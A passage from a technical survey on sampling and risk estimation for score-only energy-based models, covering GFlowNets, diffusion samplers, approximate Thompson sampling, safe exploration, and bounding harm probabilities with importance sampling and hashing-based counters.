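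Zhao and colleagues measured both the reverse and forward divergences on toxic stories. PPO, which minimises the reverse divergence, had the lowest reverse divergence (0.98 nats) but a forward divergence of 1.32 nats. Their twisted proposal had a reverse divergence of 1.11 nats and a forward divergence of 1.07 nats. On a task that required filling in missing text, a method that used exact samples to minimise the forward divergence reduced it to 4.9 nats, compared with 14.1 nats for PPO.

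Feng and colleagues add a search for new modes to the training. They scatter points with noise, run gradient descent on the energy until each point reaches a local minimum, and then spread the points around it with a short Langevin walk. Training then penalises differences in log(p/q) between these points and the sampler's own draws. Z cancels because only differences are used. On two test targets, training with this search recovered every mode. Training on the forward divergence alone missed some, as did FAB, an earlier method that Laurence Midgley and colleagues designed to improve coverage.

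### GFlowNets

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021, build an outcome through a series of choices. A GFlowNet could describe a morning by adding blocked streets one at a time. It can add the same two streets in either order, so it needs both a forward policy P_F, which chooses the next street to add, and a backward policy P_B, which gives the probability that each blocked street was the last one added.

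The trajectory balance condition requires, for every path τ that ends in an outcome x,

$$\hat Z \prod_t P_F(s_t\mid s_{t-1}) = w(x)\prod_t P_B(s_{t-1}\mid s_t),$$

where s_t is the partial outcome after t choices and Ẑ is a learned constant. Adding up both sides over all the paths to x gives Ẑ × P(x) = w(x), because the backward probabilities sum to 1. Adding up over all outcomes then gives Ẑ = Z. A network that satisfies the condition on every path therefore samples exactly from the target and reveals its normaliser. Training minimises half the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides.

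A small loss on the paths seen in training guarantees much less. Suppose a GFlowNet must reproduce route A's weights of 90, 9 and 1 in a single choice. It learns Ẑ = 99.001, gives crashes a probability of 0.00001 and balances the other two outcomes perfectly. The loss on a crash is about 24. If the network trains on its own draws, it samples a crash once in 100,000 draws on average, so its average loss is 0.00024 and training looks finished. If it trained on all three outcomes equally often, the average loss would be 8.

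Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, prove a bound that captures this:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \le c\sqrt{2\kappa L}.$$

Here L is the average loss, and c is the absolute difference between a path's forward and backward probabilities, summed over all paths. The coverage factor κ is the largest ratio of a path's share of that difference to how often training visits it. In the example, κ is 50,000, and the bound is 0.098 nats, compared with a true value of 0.069. Without κ, the sampler would seem far better than it is, judging by its loss of 0.00024. Hu, Chen and colleagues also show that training can stop with some imbalance left if the network can't represent the correction.

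Unlike the reverse KL divergence, trajectory balance doesn't require the network to train on its own samples. A courier firm can add recorded crashes to the training paths, and the loss will then penalize the network for giving crashes too little probability. The network still has to explore to find accidents that have never happened. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) gives an example in which ordinary random exploration keeps returning to a region the network has already learned and leaves others badly represented. *Mixture of GFlowNets* (Younis, Viviano and colleagues, 2026) divides the outcomes among up to 64 separately trained networks. On grid-shaped test problems with a fixed number of queries, larger groups of networks kept finding new modes, while giving the extra computing to a single network stopped helping.

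### Diffusion samplers trained from an energy

A diffusion sampler learns from an energy function instead of the data used to train an ordinary diffusion model. It simulates paths from noise to outcomes and learns a drift that makes them resemble the reverse of a process that gradually adds noise to samples from the target distribution.

He, Du and colleagues (2025) found in *No Trick, No Treat* that most such samplers depend on the gradient of the target's log-density being built into the network, which makes early training resemble a Langevin walk. They tested this on a two-dimensional target with 40 modes. The table shows how far one sampler's samples were from the target under three training objectives (lower is better).

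| Objective | With the gradient | Without it | Without it, starting from a nearly optimal sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL divergence | 0.074 | 1.497 | 0.333 |
| Variance of log(p/q) along paths | 0.064 | 1.938 | 0.014 |
| Trajectory balance | 0.054 | 4.413 | 0.015 |

The untrained samplers already covered all 40 modes, so training caused the collapse. Giving the network the log-density instead of its gradient did not prevent the collapse. *Proximal Diffusion Neural Sampler* (2025) attributes such collapse to a feedback effect in which training reinforces whichever few modes the sampler captures first. It proposes smaller, constrained training steps.

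*Improving the evaluation of samplers on multi-modal targets* (Grenioux, Noble and Gabrié, 2025) compares samplers on a mixture of two modes with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, increasing the distance between the modes and the number of dimensions.

- Variational inference with a single bell curve always collapsed to one mode. With a normalising flow, it kept both only when the modes nearly touched and the dimension was low.
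- A trained diffusion sampler did well in the easiest cases and got worse as distance and dimension grew together.
- Sequential Monte Carlo and parallel tempering recovered the proportions over a much wider range. Parallel tempering held up longer but used about 20 times as much computation.
- A diffusion method that estimates its drift with random walks, instead of a trained network, did best in high dimensions.

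The settings for all these methods were tuned using exact samples from the target. A planner with only scores has no such samples, so its results will probably be worse.

A sampler can also reach every mode and still give the modes the wrong probabilities. Xu trained one kind of diffusion sampler on a target with 32 modes. Five runs each reached a single mode and missed 57 percent of the probability. Two runs with a different limit on gradient size reached all 32 modes but put 56 percent of the probability in the wrong ones. The second version would get a perfect score if judged by the number of modes it reached, but a planner using it could be just as wrong about the risk of a crash.

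Many diffusion samplers don't provide the probability of their draws, so simple importance weighting can't be used. One remedy is to use the trained network only to propose exchanges in parallel tempering, where an acceptance rule removes the network's bias. *Accelerated Parallel Tempering via Neural Transports* (2025) reports that, in a test on a small particle system, trained samplers used alone split probability incorrectly between two modes, while the corrected versions recovered the right split.

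Xu also offers a check that takes little computation and needs only the energy, its derivatives and the sampler's draws. It searches for modes from many starting points, estimates each mode's weight from its height and curvature, and compares that weight with the share of draws that land there. On the 32-mode target, it estimated the missing probability to within about 0.001, using 2.7 percent as much computation as training. It failed on a cluster of 13 atoms at temperatures where several arrangements shared the probability. Xu proves that no check based on finitely many evaluations of the energy can certify that nothing is missing, because a narrow mode can always lie between the points evaluated.

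### Retraining the model as a generator

If the data used to fit an energy are still available, the simplest option may be to train a generator on them directly. An autoregressive model fitted by maximum likelihood learns the share of each mode from the data. From 1,000 journeys on route A with ten crashes, it could learn a crash rate of about 1 percent, plus or minus 0.3 percentage points. This does not work when the energy contains knowledge that is not in any data set, such as a hand-written safety rule, a verifier's grades or a Bayesian prior.

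The planner must then produce the training data from the energy. He et al. ran parallel tempering first and fitted an ordinary diffusion model to the resulting samples. Nearly all the diffusion samplers they compared needed several orders of magnitude more energy evaluations than this two-step method. Learning directly from an energy therefore has less of an advantage than it seems to, at least on targets that parallel tempering can sample.

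A generator gives fast, independent samples, so the planner can estimate the expected delay for hundreds of plans without running a new walk for each. Dai and Du similarly describe fine-tuning as doing the computation for inference during training instead of at every use. This saves the most computation when the same question comes up many times. A world model, however, needs a different distribution of outcomes for every state and action, and a generator trained on some of them has to extrapolate to the rest.

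Retraining also loses some of the energy's flexibility. When a road closes, the energy only needs another term, but a generator needs retraining or reweighting. Reweighting takes a lot of computation if the generator rarely produces journeys that avoid the road. Errors in the training samples also carry over to the generator, and it is unlikely to produce a type of accident that never appeared in them.

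Keeping the original energy alongside the generator avoids part of this loss. An autoregressive generator computes the probability of each sample it draws, so the planner can use the energy to compute importance weights that correct the proportions of the samples and adapt them to new energy terms. The planner can also use the energy to score recorded accidents, then compare their weights with the probabilities the generator assigns them. This comparison can reveal that the generator is missing a type of crash, even when that type never appears in its samples.

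## Exploring when beliefs can be scored but not sampled

A planner that is unsure how the world works has to act partly to learn. A widely used method is Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933. The planner draws one theory at random from its posterior, takes the action that would be best if that theory were true, updates the posterior on the result, and repeats. As evidence accumulates, the draws settle on the true theory and the planner stops experimenting.

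With a score-only posterior, the planner can compare the probabilities of any two theories, but it can't sample a theory directly. It could search for the most probable theory, but always acting on that theory can stop it from learning. A courier firm that assumes its bridge is icy every morning never crosses it, so after a year the firm has no new evidence about the bridge, even if there was never any ice. In practice, the samples come from a random walk or a trained sampler, which raises the question of how accurate these methods have to be.

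The usual measure is regret, the expected total reward lost by not choosing the best action every time:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(m^* - m_{A_t}\right),$$

where m* is the average reward of the best action and m_{A_t} is that of the action chosen at step t. Suppose a planner makes a choice worth 0.1 less than the best one time in five, forever. Its regret is 20 after 1,000 choices and 200 after 10,000. Such linear growth means that the planner never finishes learning. If regret grows only as √T, it is 32 after 1,000 choices and 100 after 10,000, so the average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. Exact Thompson sampling achieves such sublinear regret under standard conditions.

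### Sampling too widely or too narrowly

*Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) shows how approximate draws can spoil this. Its first example is a bandit problem, a repeated choice among fixed options called arms. Arm 1 gives an average reward of 0.6 and arm 2 gives 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. The prior is misleading because its mean is 0.1 for arm 1 and 0.9 for arm 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each.

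They ran 1,000 simulations of 100 steps with exact draws, and did the same with two approximations that kept the posterior's centre but multiplied its standard deviations by 4.5 and 0.3 respectively. The probabilities below follow from this set-up, assuming the observed averages equal the true ones.

| Situation | Exact | Too wide | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying arm 1 at the first step | 13% | 40% | 0.008% |
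| Trying arm 1 after many tries of arm 2 alone | 21% | 43% | 0.4% |
| Choosing arm 2 after 50 tries of each | 0.8% | 29% | almost 0% |

Both approximations had more regret than exact sampling. The wide approximation keeps choosing the worse arm long after the evidence is clear. The narrow one rarely tries the better arm, so it may never gather enough evidence to correct the wrong prior.

### Why a small constant error is not enough

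Phan and colleagues then ask whether regret must be sublinear if the sampler's error always stays below some small constant. They measure error with the α-divergence,

$$D_\alpha(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}\left(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]-1\right),$$

where P is the posterior, Q is the sampler's distribution, and p and q are their densities. As α approaches 0, this becomes the reverse KL divergence, which variational samplers minimise. As α approaches 1, it becomes the forward KL divergence. For every α and every error threshold, they construct a case in which regret is linear.

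When α is above 0, the sampler can keep choosing the worse arm a fixed share of the time. The proof constructs such a sampler by dividing the probability of every theory in which arm 1 is best by a number r slightly above 1, then adding the difference to theories in which arm 2 is best. The sampler then picks arm 1 with probability at most 1/r, even when the posterior probability that arm 1 is best is close to 1, while the forward divergence is at most log r. With a limit of 0.01 nats, the sampler can still pick the worse arm about 1 percent of the time forever. Likewise, a random walk within total variation distance 0.05 of the posterior can pick the worse arm 5 percent of the time forever.

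When α is below 1, the sampler can leave out the truth entirely. Suppose the planner is 90 percent sure that arm 2 is best, and that results from arm 2 give no information about the difference between the arms. For example, the arms could be two routes, where a trip on the second reveals only the weather, which affects both equally. A sampler that never draws a theory favouring arm 1 has a reverse divergence of −log 0.9, or 0.105 nats. It always picks arm 2, so neither the belief nor the divergence changes. If arm 1 is in fact better, regret grows by the full gap between the arms at every step. A variational sampler that drops a mode makes the same kind of error, but here the omission also determines which data the planner collects, so no evidence ever contradicts it.

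### Forced exploration

A planner can fix this second failure by occasionally choosing an action uniformly at random. The probability of a random choice at step t must fall to zero, but slowly enough that the probabilities sum to infinity. A probability of 1/t works, and it produces about 10 random choices in the first 10,000 steps and 14 in the first million. Phan and colleagues prove that regret is then sublinear for any α of 0 or below, which includes the reverse KL divergence, even if the sampler's error is a large constant.

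The proof first uses a lemma that Daniel Russo published in 2016, which shows that if the planner tries every action infinitely often, the posterior probability of the truly best action approaches 1. Because the reverse divergence is bounded, the sampler must then follow the posterior. For example, a sampler with a divergence of 0.105 nats can choose arm 2 at most 8 percent of the time when the posterior gives that arm a 1 percent chance of being best, and at most 1.2 percent of the time when the chance is one in a million. The lemma holds for some standard families of rewards and priors, such as Gaussian rewards of known variance with independent Gaussian priors.

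Forced exploration doesn't help a sampler that makes a share of its choices badly even when the posterior is right. In the two-armed simulations, it lowered regret for the narrow approximation but not the wide one. In a problem with 50 arms and 3,000 steps, it helped the common methods of ensemble sampling, which keeps a few models and picks one at random, and mean-field variational inference, which ignores correlations between arms.

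Phan and colleagues also swapped the data between samplers. An exact sampler that learned from the narrow approximation's data did about as badly as the approximation, and the narrow approximation did much better with the exact sampler's data. For the wide approximation, swapping the data changed little. A developer can run the same test on a model small enough to sample exactly. The sampler needs more exploration if better data fix the problem, and more accurate draws if they don't.

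Another approach is to limit the error in both directions. In *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems*, Huang, Lam and colleagues (2022) replace the random draw with a rule that compares a high quantile of each action's posterior and picks the action with the highest. For rewards of 0 or 1, regret grows at roughly √T if the sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences is bounded. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024) likewise finds that bounding a single divergence is not enough, but that a stronger condition preserves the rate at which regret grows. A planner with only scores will struggle to check such conditions, because estimating the forward divergence requires samples from the posterior.

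### Making the error shrink

If a constant error is too large, the sampler's error must shrink quickly as data arrive. *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* (Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two arms whose average rewards are 1 and 0. After n tries of the worse arm, the sampler draws from the true posterior with probability 1 − n^−a and otherwise returns a value of 2 for the worse arm. The total variation error is at most n^−a, yet regret over T choices grows at least as fast as T^(1−a). Ignoring constants, an error that shrinks as 1/√n leads to a regret of about 200 over 10,000 choices, while one that shrinks as 1/n leads to about 10. The best possible regret in such problems grows as log T, and reaching it requires an error of about 1/n.

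Mazumdar and colleagues reach logarithmic regret with Langevin walks, which need only the gradient of the unnormalised log-posterior. After n observations, the posterior is about 1/√n wide, so the walk takes steps of size proportional to 1/n. Each walk starts where the previous one ended, which is close to the new target because one more observation moves the posterior only slightly. A fixed number of steps per round is therefore enough, whereas a walk that started afresh each round would need more and more. Under slightly stronger assumptions, each step can use a fixed number of past observations.

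Their method also widens the final draws by a fixed factor. With few data, the posterior may underestimate the best arm, and wider draws give that arm a chance to be tried again. Overly wide draws are therefore less harmful than the two-armed example suggests, as long as they still narrow as data accumulate.

The guarantee assumes that the log-likelihood of the rewards is smooth and strongly concave in the unknown parameters and that the prior is log-concave, so the posterior has a single mode. But "the bridge ices over" and "the bridge doesn't ice over" would normally be two separate modes, and a planner whose walk got stuck in the first would never send the van across.

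Later work relaxes these conditions or reduces the computation.

- *Isoperimetry is All We Need* (2024) proves sublinear regret for Langevin sampling in reinforcement learning. It replaces log-concavity with a log-Sobolev inequality, a condition that makes a Langevin walk converge exponentially fast even if the energy isn't convex. With well-separated modes, however, that rate can still be too slow to be useful.
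- Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective*, take one Langevin step per reward, using only the newest reward. They average the result into a running estimate, then add Gaussian noise to choose the next arm. With K arms, regret is at most about √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. The proof again assumes strong log-concavity and smoothness.
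- Lin, Asad and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, extend Langevin exploration to sequences of decisions in which transitions and rewards are linear in known features, the form that spectral representations aim for. If the policy's features are expressive enough, reducing the shortfall from the optimum tenfold takes about 100 times as many trajectories when the planner reuses old data, and 10,000 times as many when it doesn't.

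These guarantees leave some practical problems. Wang and colleagues found that regret could grow almost linearly if the planner tried each arm too few times at the start or averaged over too few recent rewards. Values around 20 worked well for both. With 50 arms, 20 tries each would mean 1,000 compulsory tries before the sampler makes its first choice.

In Lin and colleagues' method, overestimating an action's value encourages the planner to try it. A single Langevin sample overestimates the value only with some constant probability, so the method draws several samples and uses the largest. If each sample had a 16 percent chance of being an overestimate, at least one of 25 independent samples would be an overestimate about 99 percent of the time. The number of samples has to grow with the number of features.

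*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (2025) examines approximate sampling for a variant of Thompson sampling that adds a bonus to the likelihood to encourage exploration. A score-only planner can include such a bonus as another energy term. Approximate sampling is unnecessary when the posterior is simple. In *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling*, Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati (2025) keep a separate Gaussian belief for each state-action pair in a finite table, sample from these beliefs directly, and prove nearly optimal regret.

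### Actions that are not safe to try

Forced exploration assumes that the planner can survive every action. Suppose a courier explores on journey t with probability 1/t, and when exploring picks route A or B with equal probability. Each trip on B has a 10 percent chance of a crash. The probability of at least one crash from the forced trips on B alone is 39 percent within 10,000 journeys and 51 percent within a million, and it approaches 1 as the journeys continue. Regret doesn't capture this risk, because it counts a crash as one bad reward and assumes that the courier can keep choosing routes afterward.

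The problem is general. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that most algorithms with regret guarantees rely on trying everything and assume that every mistake is recoverable. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a related result about agents that are certain to become optimal eventually in any environment they consider possible. Unless such an agent can count on near-maximal rewards forever, it eventually makes every conceivable event, including its own destruction, either happen or become inaccessible.

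Sublinear regret is also too weak a goal when mistakes are irreversible, since √T crashes in T journeys is sublinear but still means 100 crashes in 10,000 journeys. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) instead aims for total regret that approaches zero as the planned number of steps grows. To keep the expected number of extra crashes below 0.01 over 10,000 journeys, the average extra risk per journey must be below one in a million.

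As a precaution, the planner can explore only vetted actions, such as routes whose estimated crash risk is below a limit, although that risk is hard to estimate from scores alone. If the forced choices and the sampler's own choices stay within the vetted set, the theorem of Phan and colleagues applies to the smaller problem, so regret is sublinear compared with the best vetted action. If an unvetted route is better than that action by 0.1 per journey, the planner still loses 0.1 on every journey.

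The planner may never learn whether the actions it leaves untried are better. Russo's lemma also shows that if the planner tries an action only finitely often, the posterior probability that this action is best never falls to zero. This remaining uncertainty could lead the sampler to keep picking unvetted actions, so restricting only the forced choices would be a mistake.

The lemma requires the planner to try every action infinitely often, but not equally often. The planner could therefore draw its forced choices from the routes human couriers take, in the same proportions. If those couriers crash on one journey in 1,000, ten forced journeys add about 0.01 expected crashes. The guarantee then covers only the routes that couriers sometimes use.

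A planner can also enlarge the vetted set as it learns. Safe Bayesian optimisation needs at least one setting known to be safe to start from. It measures the known safe settings and adds neighbouring ones that the measurements show to be safe. If a van is safe at 30 kilometres per hour and its risk can change only slowly with speed, then 32 may be safe too. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) guarantees nearly the best result within the set reachable this way. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) treats finding the best result in that set as the natural objective. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) also assumes a known safe policy and measures regret against the best safe one.

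A gap between safe regions can put the best action out of reach. In a demonstration from *BOATS* (2024), settings from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15 were safe, and the best was 14. The search started in the lower region and never reached the upper one. *GoSafe* (2021) crosses such gaps by testing possibly unsafe settings with a backup policy ready to take over. This works only if the backup can still prevent the harm. For example, braking can slow a speeding van on a dry road but may not help on an icy bridge.

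Plaut and colleagues let the planner ask a mentor instead, such as a human dispatcher. They prove that, in general, an algorithm either asks constantly or almost certainly causes a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are recoverable, their algorithm's regret and its rate of questions both approach zero as the number of steps grows.

### Exploration from contrastive training

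All these methods add exploration deliberately, by randomising or by favouring uncertain actions. Du and colleagues claim that a planner with an energy-based model explores without either. Their robot follows a plan until the actual states differ from the planned ones, and the model then trains on the real transitions and on the planned ones up to that point. Training never directly raises or lowers the energy of transitions far from the robot's experience, so those energies drift. Eventually some unexplored region gets a low energy, and the planner steers the robot there.

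In a maze, the energy-based planner covered the whole area in the time that random actions took to explore one hallway. On a simulated robot arm, Du and colleagues divided the space into small cubes and counted how many the fingertip entered. Over four runs, the planner reached the maximum of 116 far sooner than random actions, which needed more than 200,000 steps. Du and colleagues compared the planner only with random actions, and they call their results preliminary. The proposed mechanism also doesn't guarantee that the planner visits every region, because the drift in energies doesn't measure uncertainty. An unfamiliar and dangerous region can get a low energy as easily as a harmless one.

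Later studies of contrastive reinforcement learning provide a clearer mechanism, though for a different kind of model. These agents learn to score how likely an action is to lead to a given future state. They train by picking, from several state-action pairs, the one that led to that state. Because the wrong options are alternative actions rather than alternative outcomes, the free constant depends only on the future state, and the planner can safely compare actions. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) found that such agents explored well without any rewards when they always aimed for one distant goal, but could not explain why.

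*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the exploration to the learned representations. The agent moves towards states whose representation resembles the goal's. When a path fails to reach the goal, training makes the representations of the states along it less like the goal's, so the agent looks elsewhere. The paper proves this for a simplified case in which the goal's representation stays fixed and the explored region doesn't contain the goal. A version that used tables instead of neural networks explored the same way.

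Park, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, consider it unclear whether this kind of exploration and larger networks alone are enough for much longer tasks. They add a planner that chooses how many intermediate goals to set. Their agent learned to build towers of up to eight cubes without rewards or demonstrations, while established exploration methods never succeeded in a billion steps.

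Bastankhah and colleagues' theory also predicts that the agent avoids states with low similarity to the goal, and they report preliminary results on using this for safer exploration. Without this safety measure, a state becomes less attractive to the agent only after it has tried a path through that state, so it has no protection against an accident that is fatal the first time.

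## Estimating how likely a plan is to cause harm

A planner that explores only vetted routes has to know how likely each route is to end in a crash. In a score-only model, that probability is a ratio of weights,

$$P(\text{harm}\mid a)=\frac{W_H(a)}{Z(a)}=\frac{W_H(a)}{W_H(a)+W_S(a)},$$

where W_H is the total weight of the harmful outcomes of action a and W_S is the total weight of the safe ones. For route A, this is 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01. Any constant that training leaves free for each action multiplies both totals and cancels, but an error in a mode's share of the weight does not.

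Both totals usually have too many terms to add up, so the planner has to estimate them. If its estimates of log W_H and log Z can each be off by 0.5, the errors can combine to 1, which would put the estimated risk off by a factor of 2.7. The estimate for route A could then be from 0.0037 to 0.027, and a firm with a 2 percent limit couldn't tell whether the route meets it. The estimate for route B could be from 0.037 to 0.27, so a check that blocks routes above 5 percent might not block it.

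### Finding harm and ruling it out

Weights are positive, so every crash that a search finds adds to W_H. If a search of route A finds crashes with a total weight of 0.6, W_H is at least 0.6. An upper bound is much harder to establish, because it requires showing that no heavy crashes remain among the unscored outcomes.

Certifying a plan requires an upper bound on W_H but only a lower bound on W_S. If crashes have a total weight of at most 2 and the planner has found safe journeys with a total weight of 90, the risk is at most 2/92, or 2.2 percent. Safe journeys are easy to find, so nearly all the difficulty is in bounding the weight of crashes.

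Independent exact samples would give an upper bound on the risk without any totals. If the true risk is p, the chance of no crash in n draws is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5 percent once p exceeds about 3/n. After 10,000 draws without a crash, the 95 percent upper bound is about 0.0003.

A random walk of 10,000 steps without a crash is weaker evidence than 10,000 independent draws, because successive steps resemble each other. If the walk has a correlation time of 500 steps, meaning that it takes about 500 steps to produce the equivalent of a fresh draw, the run is equivalent to about 20 independent draws. The bound is then 0.14, nearly 500 times higher than for 10,000 independent draws. On route B, where the true risk is 10 percent, 20 independent draws contain no crash 12 percent of the time. Certifying a risk below 2 percent would take about 149 crash-free draws, or 75,000 steps.

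The correlation time is itself estimated from the walk. A walk that has visited only ordinary journeys may move among them quickly and appear to have a correlation time of 5 steps, which would give a bound of 0.0015. This bound is meaningless if crashes form a separate mode that the walk can't reach.

### Annealed importance sampling

A planner can instead estimate the totals directly. Annealed importance sampling (Neal, 2001) is a widely used way to estimate Z. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) describes it as replacing one large importance-sampling step with a chain of small ones.

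Annealed importance sampling uses the same flattened targets as the staged version of sequential Monte Carlo, but without resampling. Each run starts with a draw from a simple distribution whose normaliser Z₁ is known. At every stage, the method multiplies a running importance weight by the ratio of the outcome's weight under the new target to its weight under the old one, then takes a random-walk step. The average of the final importance weights over many runs, multiplied by Z₁, estimates Z.

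Suppose a run for route B starts by picking one of the three outcomes at random, so each has a starting weight of 1 and Z₁ = 3. With one halfway stage, the intermediate weights are the square roots of 120, 60 and 20, which are 10.95, 7.75 and 4.47. A run that starts at a late delivery and moves to an on-time one gives an estimate of 3 × 7.75 × 10.95 = 255. A run that starts at a crash and moves to a late delivery gives 3 × 4.47 × 7.75 = 104. The average over all possible runs is exactly 200, even if the random-walk steps mix poorly.

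As in ordinary importance sampling, a few rare runs can account for much of the average, and a planner that misses them will underestimate Z. Large overestimates are unlikely because the estimate is positive and averages Z. If it exceeded 20Z more than 5 percent of the time, its average would be higher than Z. Grosse and colleagues therefore treat the logarithm of the estimate as a probabilistic lower bound on log Z.

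The same method estimates W_H if the target includes only harmful outcomes. It again gives a lower bound, so the true weight of crashes could be high even if the estimate is low.

### Bounds from both sides

Grosse and colleagues developed bidirectional Monte Carlo, which provides the missing upper bound. It starts with one exact sample from the target distribution and runs the stages backwards to the simple starting distribution. This gives an unbiased estimate of 1/Z. By the same argument as before, its reciprocal, which estimates Z, falls below Z/20 at most 5 percent of the time. With more stages, the forward and backward estimates both approach Z, so the gap between them shows how much error remains.

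Repeating the runs tightens the bounds. A single forward estimate exceeds 2Z less than half the time, and five independent estimates all exceed it less than 4 percent of the time, so half the smallest estimate is a lower bound on Z with at least 96 percent confidence. Similarly, twice the largest of five backward estimates is an upper bound, but each backward run needs its own independent exact sample.

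When the two estimates agree to within 1 nat, Grosse and colleagues accept the result as the true value, because an error of a few nats rarely matters when comparing statistical models. But an error of 3 nats in the weight of crashes on route A would change the estimated probability of a crash from 1 percent to 17 percent or 0.05 percent. Tight bounds on Z don't solve this, because crashes make up only 1 percent of Z on route A, and removing them all would change log Z by only 0.01. An upper bound on W_H requires backward runs that start from crashes drawn in proportion to their weights in the model. Recorded crashes can't be used as starting points because they come from the world, not the model.

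One can get an exact sample from a Bayesian posterior by simulating the data. A courier firm could draw a theory about which streets ice over from its prior, then simulate a winter's deliveries under that theory. The theory is then an exact sample from the posterior given the simulated winter. This lets the firm measure its estimator's error on simulated winters that resemble the real one. The firm has no such sample for the real winter, and Grosse and colleagues knew of no way to get accurate upper bounds on real data. If the firm starts from an approximate sample and the sampler has missed an important mode, the supposed upper bound can be too low.

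### Counting with a constraint solver

Hashing gives upper and lower bounds on the probability of harm without needing an exact sample. It relies on a constraint solver, a program that either finds an outcome satisfying a list of logical conditions or proves that none exists.

Suppose all 2^100 patterns of blocked streets are equally likely, and a firm wants to know how many would trap an ambulance. A random parity constraint selects each street with probability 1/2, then uses a coin toss to decide whether the number of blocked streets among those selected must be even or odd. Each pattern satisfies the constraint with probability 1/2, independently of any other single pattern. Fourteen such constraints keep about one pattern in 16,384, so if a million patterns would trap an ambulance, about 61 should remain. The solver might find 58 and prove there are no more, which gives an estimate of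 58 × 16,384, or about 950,000. Repeating this with new constraints and taking the median makes it unlikely that a badly unrepresentative sample will distort the estimate.

Sampling can't prove that no 59th pattern exists. The random constraints apply across the whole space, so a cluster of harmful patterns still contributes its share to the slice even if no random walk would reach it. *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) notes that counters based on sampling often scale well but offer either no guarantee or a one-sided guarantee that can be arbitrarily loose.

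This method is called ApproxMC, and *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013) introduced it. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, state its guarantee as

$$\Pr\left[\frac{N}{1+\varepsilon}\le \hat N\le (1+\varepsilon)N\right]\ge 1-\delta,$$

where N is the true count and N̂ is the estimate. For ε = 0.8, the solver has to list up to about 72 solutions per slice, and for ε = 0.1 about 1,300. Dividing the count by 2^100 gives the probability that a random pattern is harmful, with the same relative error. *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026) mentions a similar use, finding the probability that a random input violates a required property of a circuit.

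High confidence takes much more computation. Yang and Meel (2023), in *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting*, call this the critical weakness of hashing methods. Their rounding technique made an approximate model counter four times faster and let it solve 204 more of 1,890 test problems.

The guarantee also assumes the software is correct. Tan and colleagues wrote a machine-checked proof of the algorithm's guarantee and a program that checks the solver's key claims after each run. Given the same time and memory as the counter, the program fully certified 84.7 percent of the runs that produced certificates. In the process, they found a bug in the solver's handling of parity constraints, a slight bias in the random bits, and minor flaws in the original mathematical analysis.

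### When outcomes have different weights

ApproxMC counts outcomes, whereas an energy gives them unequal weights. Ermon, Gomes and colleagues (2013), in *Taming the Curse of Dimensionality*, extended hashing to weighted sums with an algorithm called WISH. Imagine ranking all 2^n outcomes from heaviest to lightest, and let b_i be the weight of the outcome at rank 2^i. Between ranks 2^i and 2^{i+1}, every weight lies between b_{i+1} and b_i, so

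$$b_0+\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}2^i\,b_{i+1}\ \le\ Z\ \le\ b_0+\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}2^i\,b_i .$$

The right-hand side is at most twice the left, so for 100 streets, 101 well-chosen weights would determine Z to within a factor of two.

To estimate b_i, WISH adds i random parity constraints and finds the heaviest outcome that satisfies them all. About one of the 2^i heaviest outcomes should remain, so the weight of the outcome it finds is usually close to b_i. WISH repeats this with new constraints and takes the median weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final estimate is within a factor of 16 of Z.

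With the settings used in the proof, WISH would have to solve about 330,000 optimisation problems for 100 variables and 95 percent confidence, and each problem is hard in the worst case. Its guarantee of accuracy within a factor of 16 is also too loose for most decisions about risk. If WISH estimated the weights of crashes and safe journeys on route A at exactly 1 and 99, the guarantee would only be that the risk of a crash is between 0.00004 and 0.72. Applying WISH to four independent copies of the model reduces the factor to 2, but each optimisation problem then has 400 variables.

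If the solver runs out of time before proving that it has found the heaviest outcome, only the lower bound still holds. As a partial remedy, *Optimization With Parity Constraints* (2013) restates the result that solutions within a factor L of the best still give an estimate within a factor of 16L. But this requires knowing L, which again depends on outcomes the solver hasn't found.

Using 642 processor cores, Ermon and colleagues solved every optimisation problem for Ising models of up to 60 variables within an eight-hour limit. Brute force could handle about 25 variables at the time. On grids of 100 variables with a 15-minute limit, the estimates were often accurate but no longer had the full guarantee. Ermon and colleagues also estimated that there are at least 1.6 × 10^21 valid Sudoku grids, and the true number is 6.7 × 10^21. Two standard approximations without a solver failed to find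 a single valid grid.

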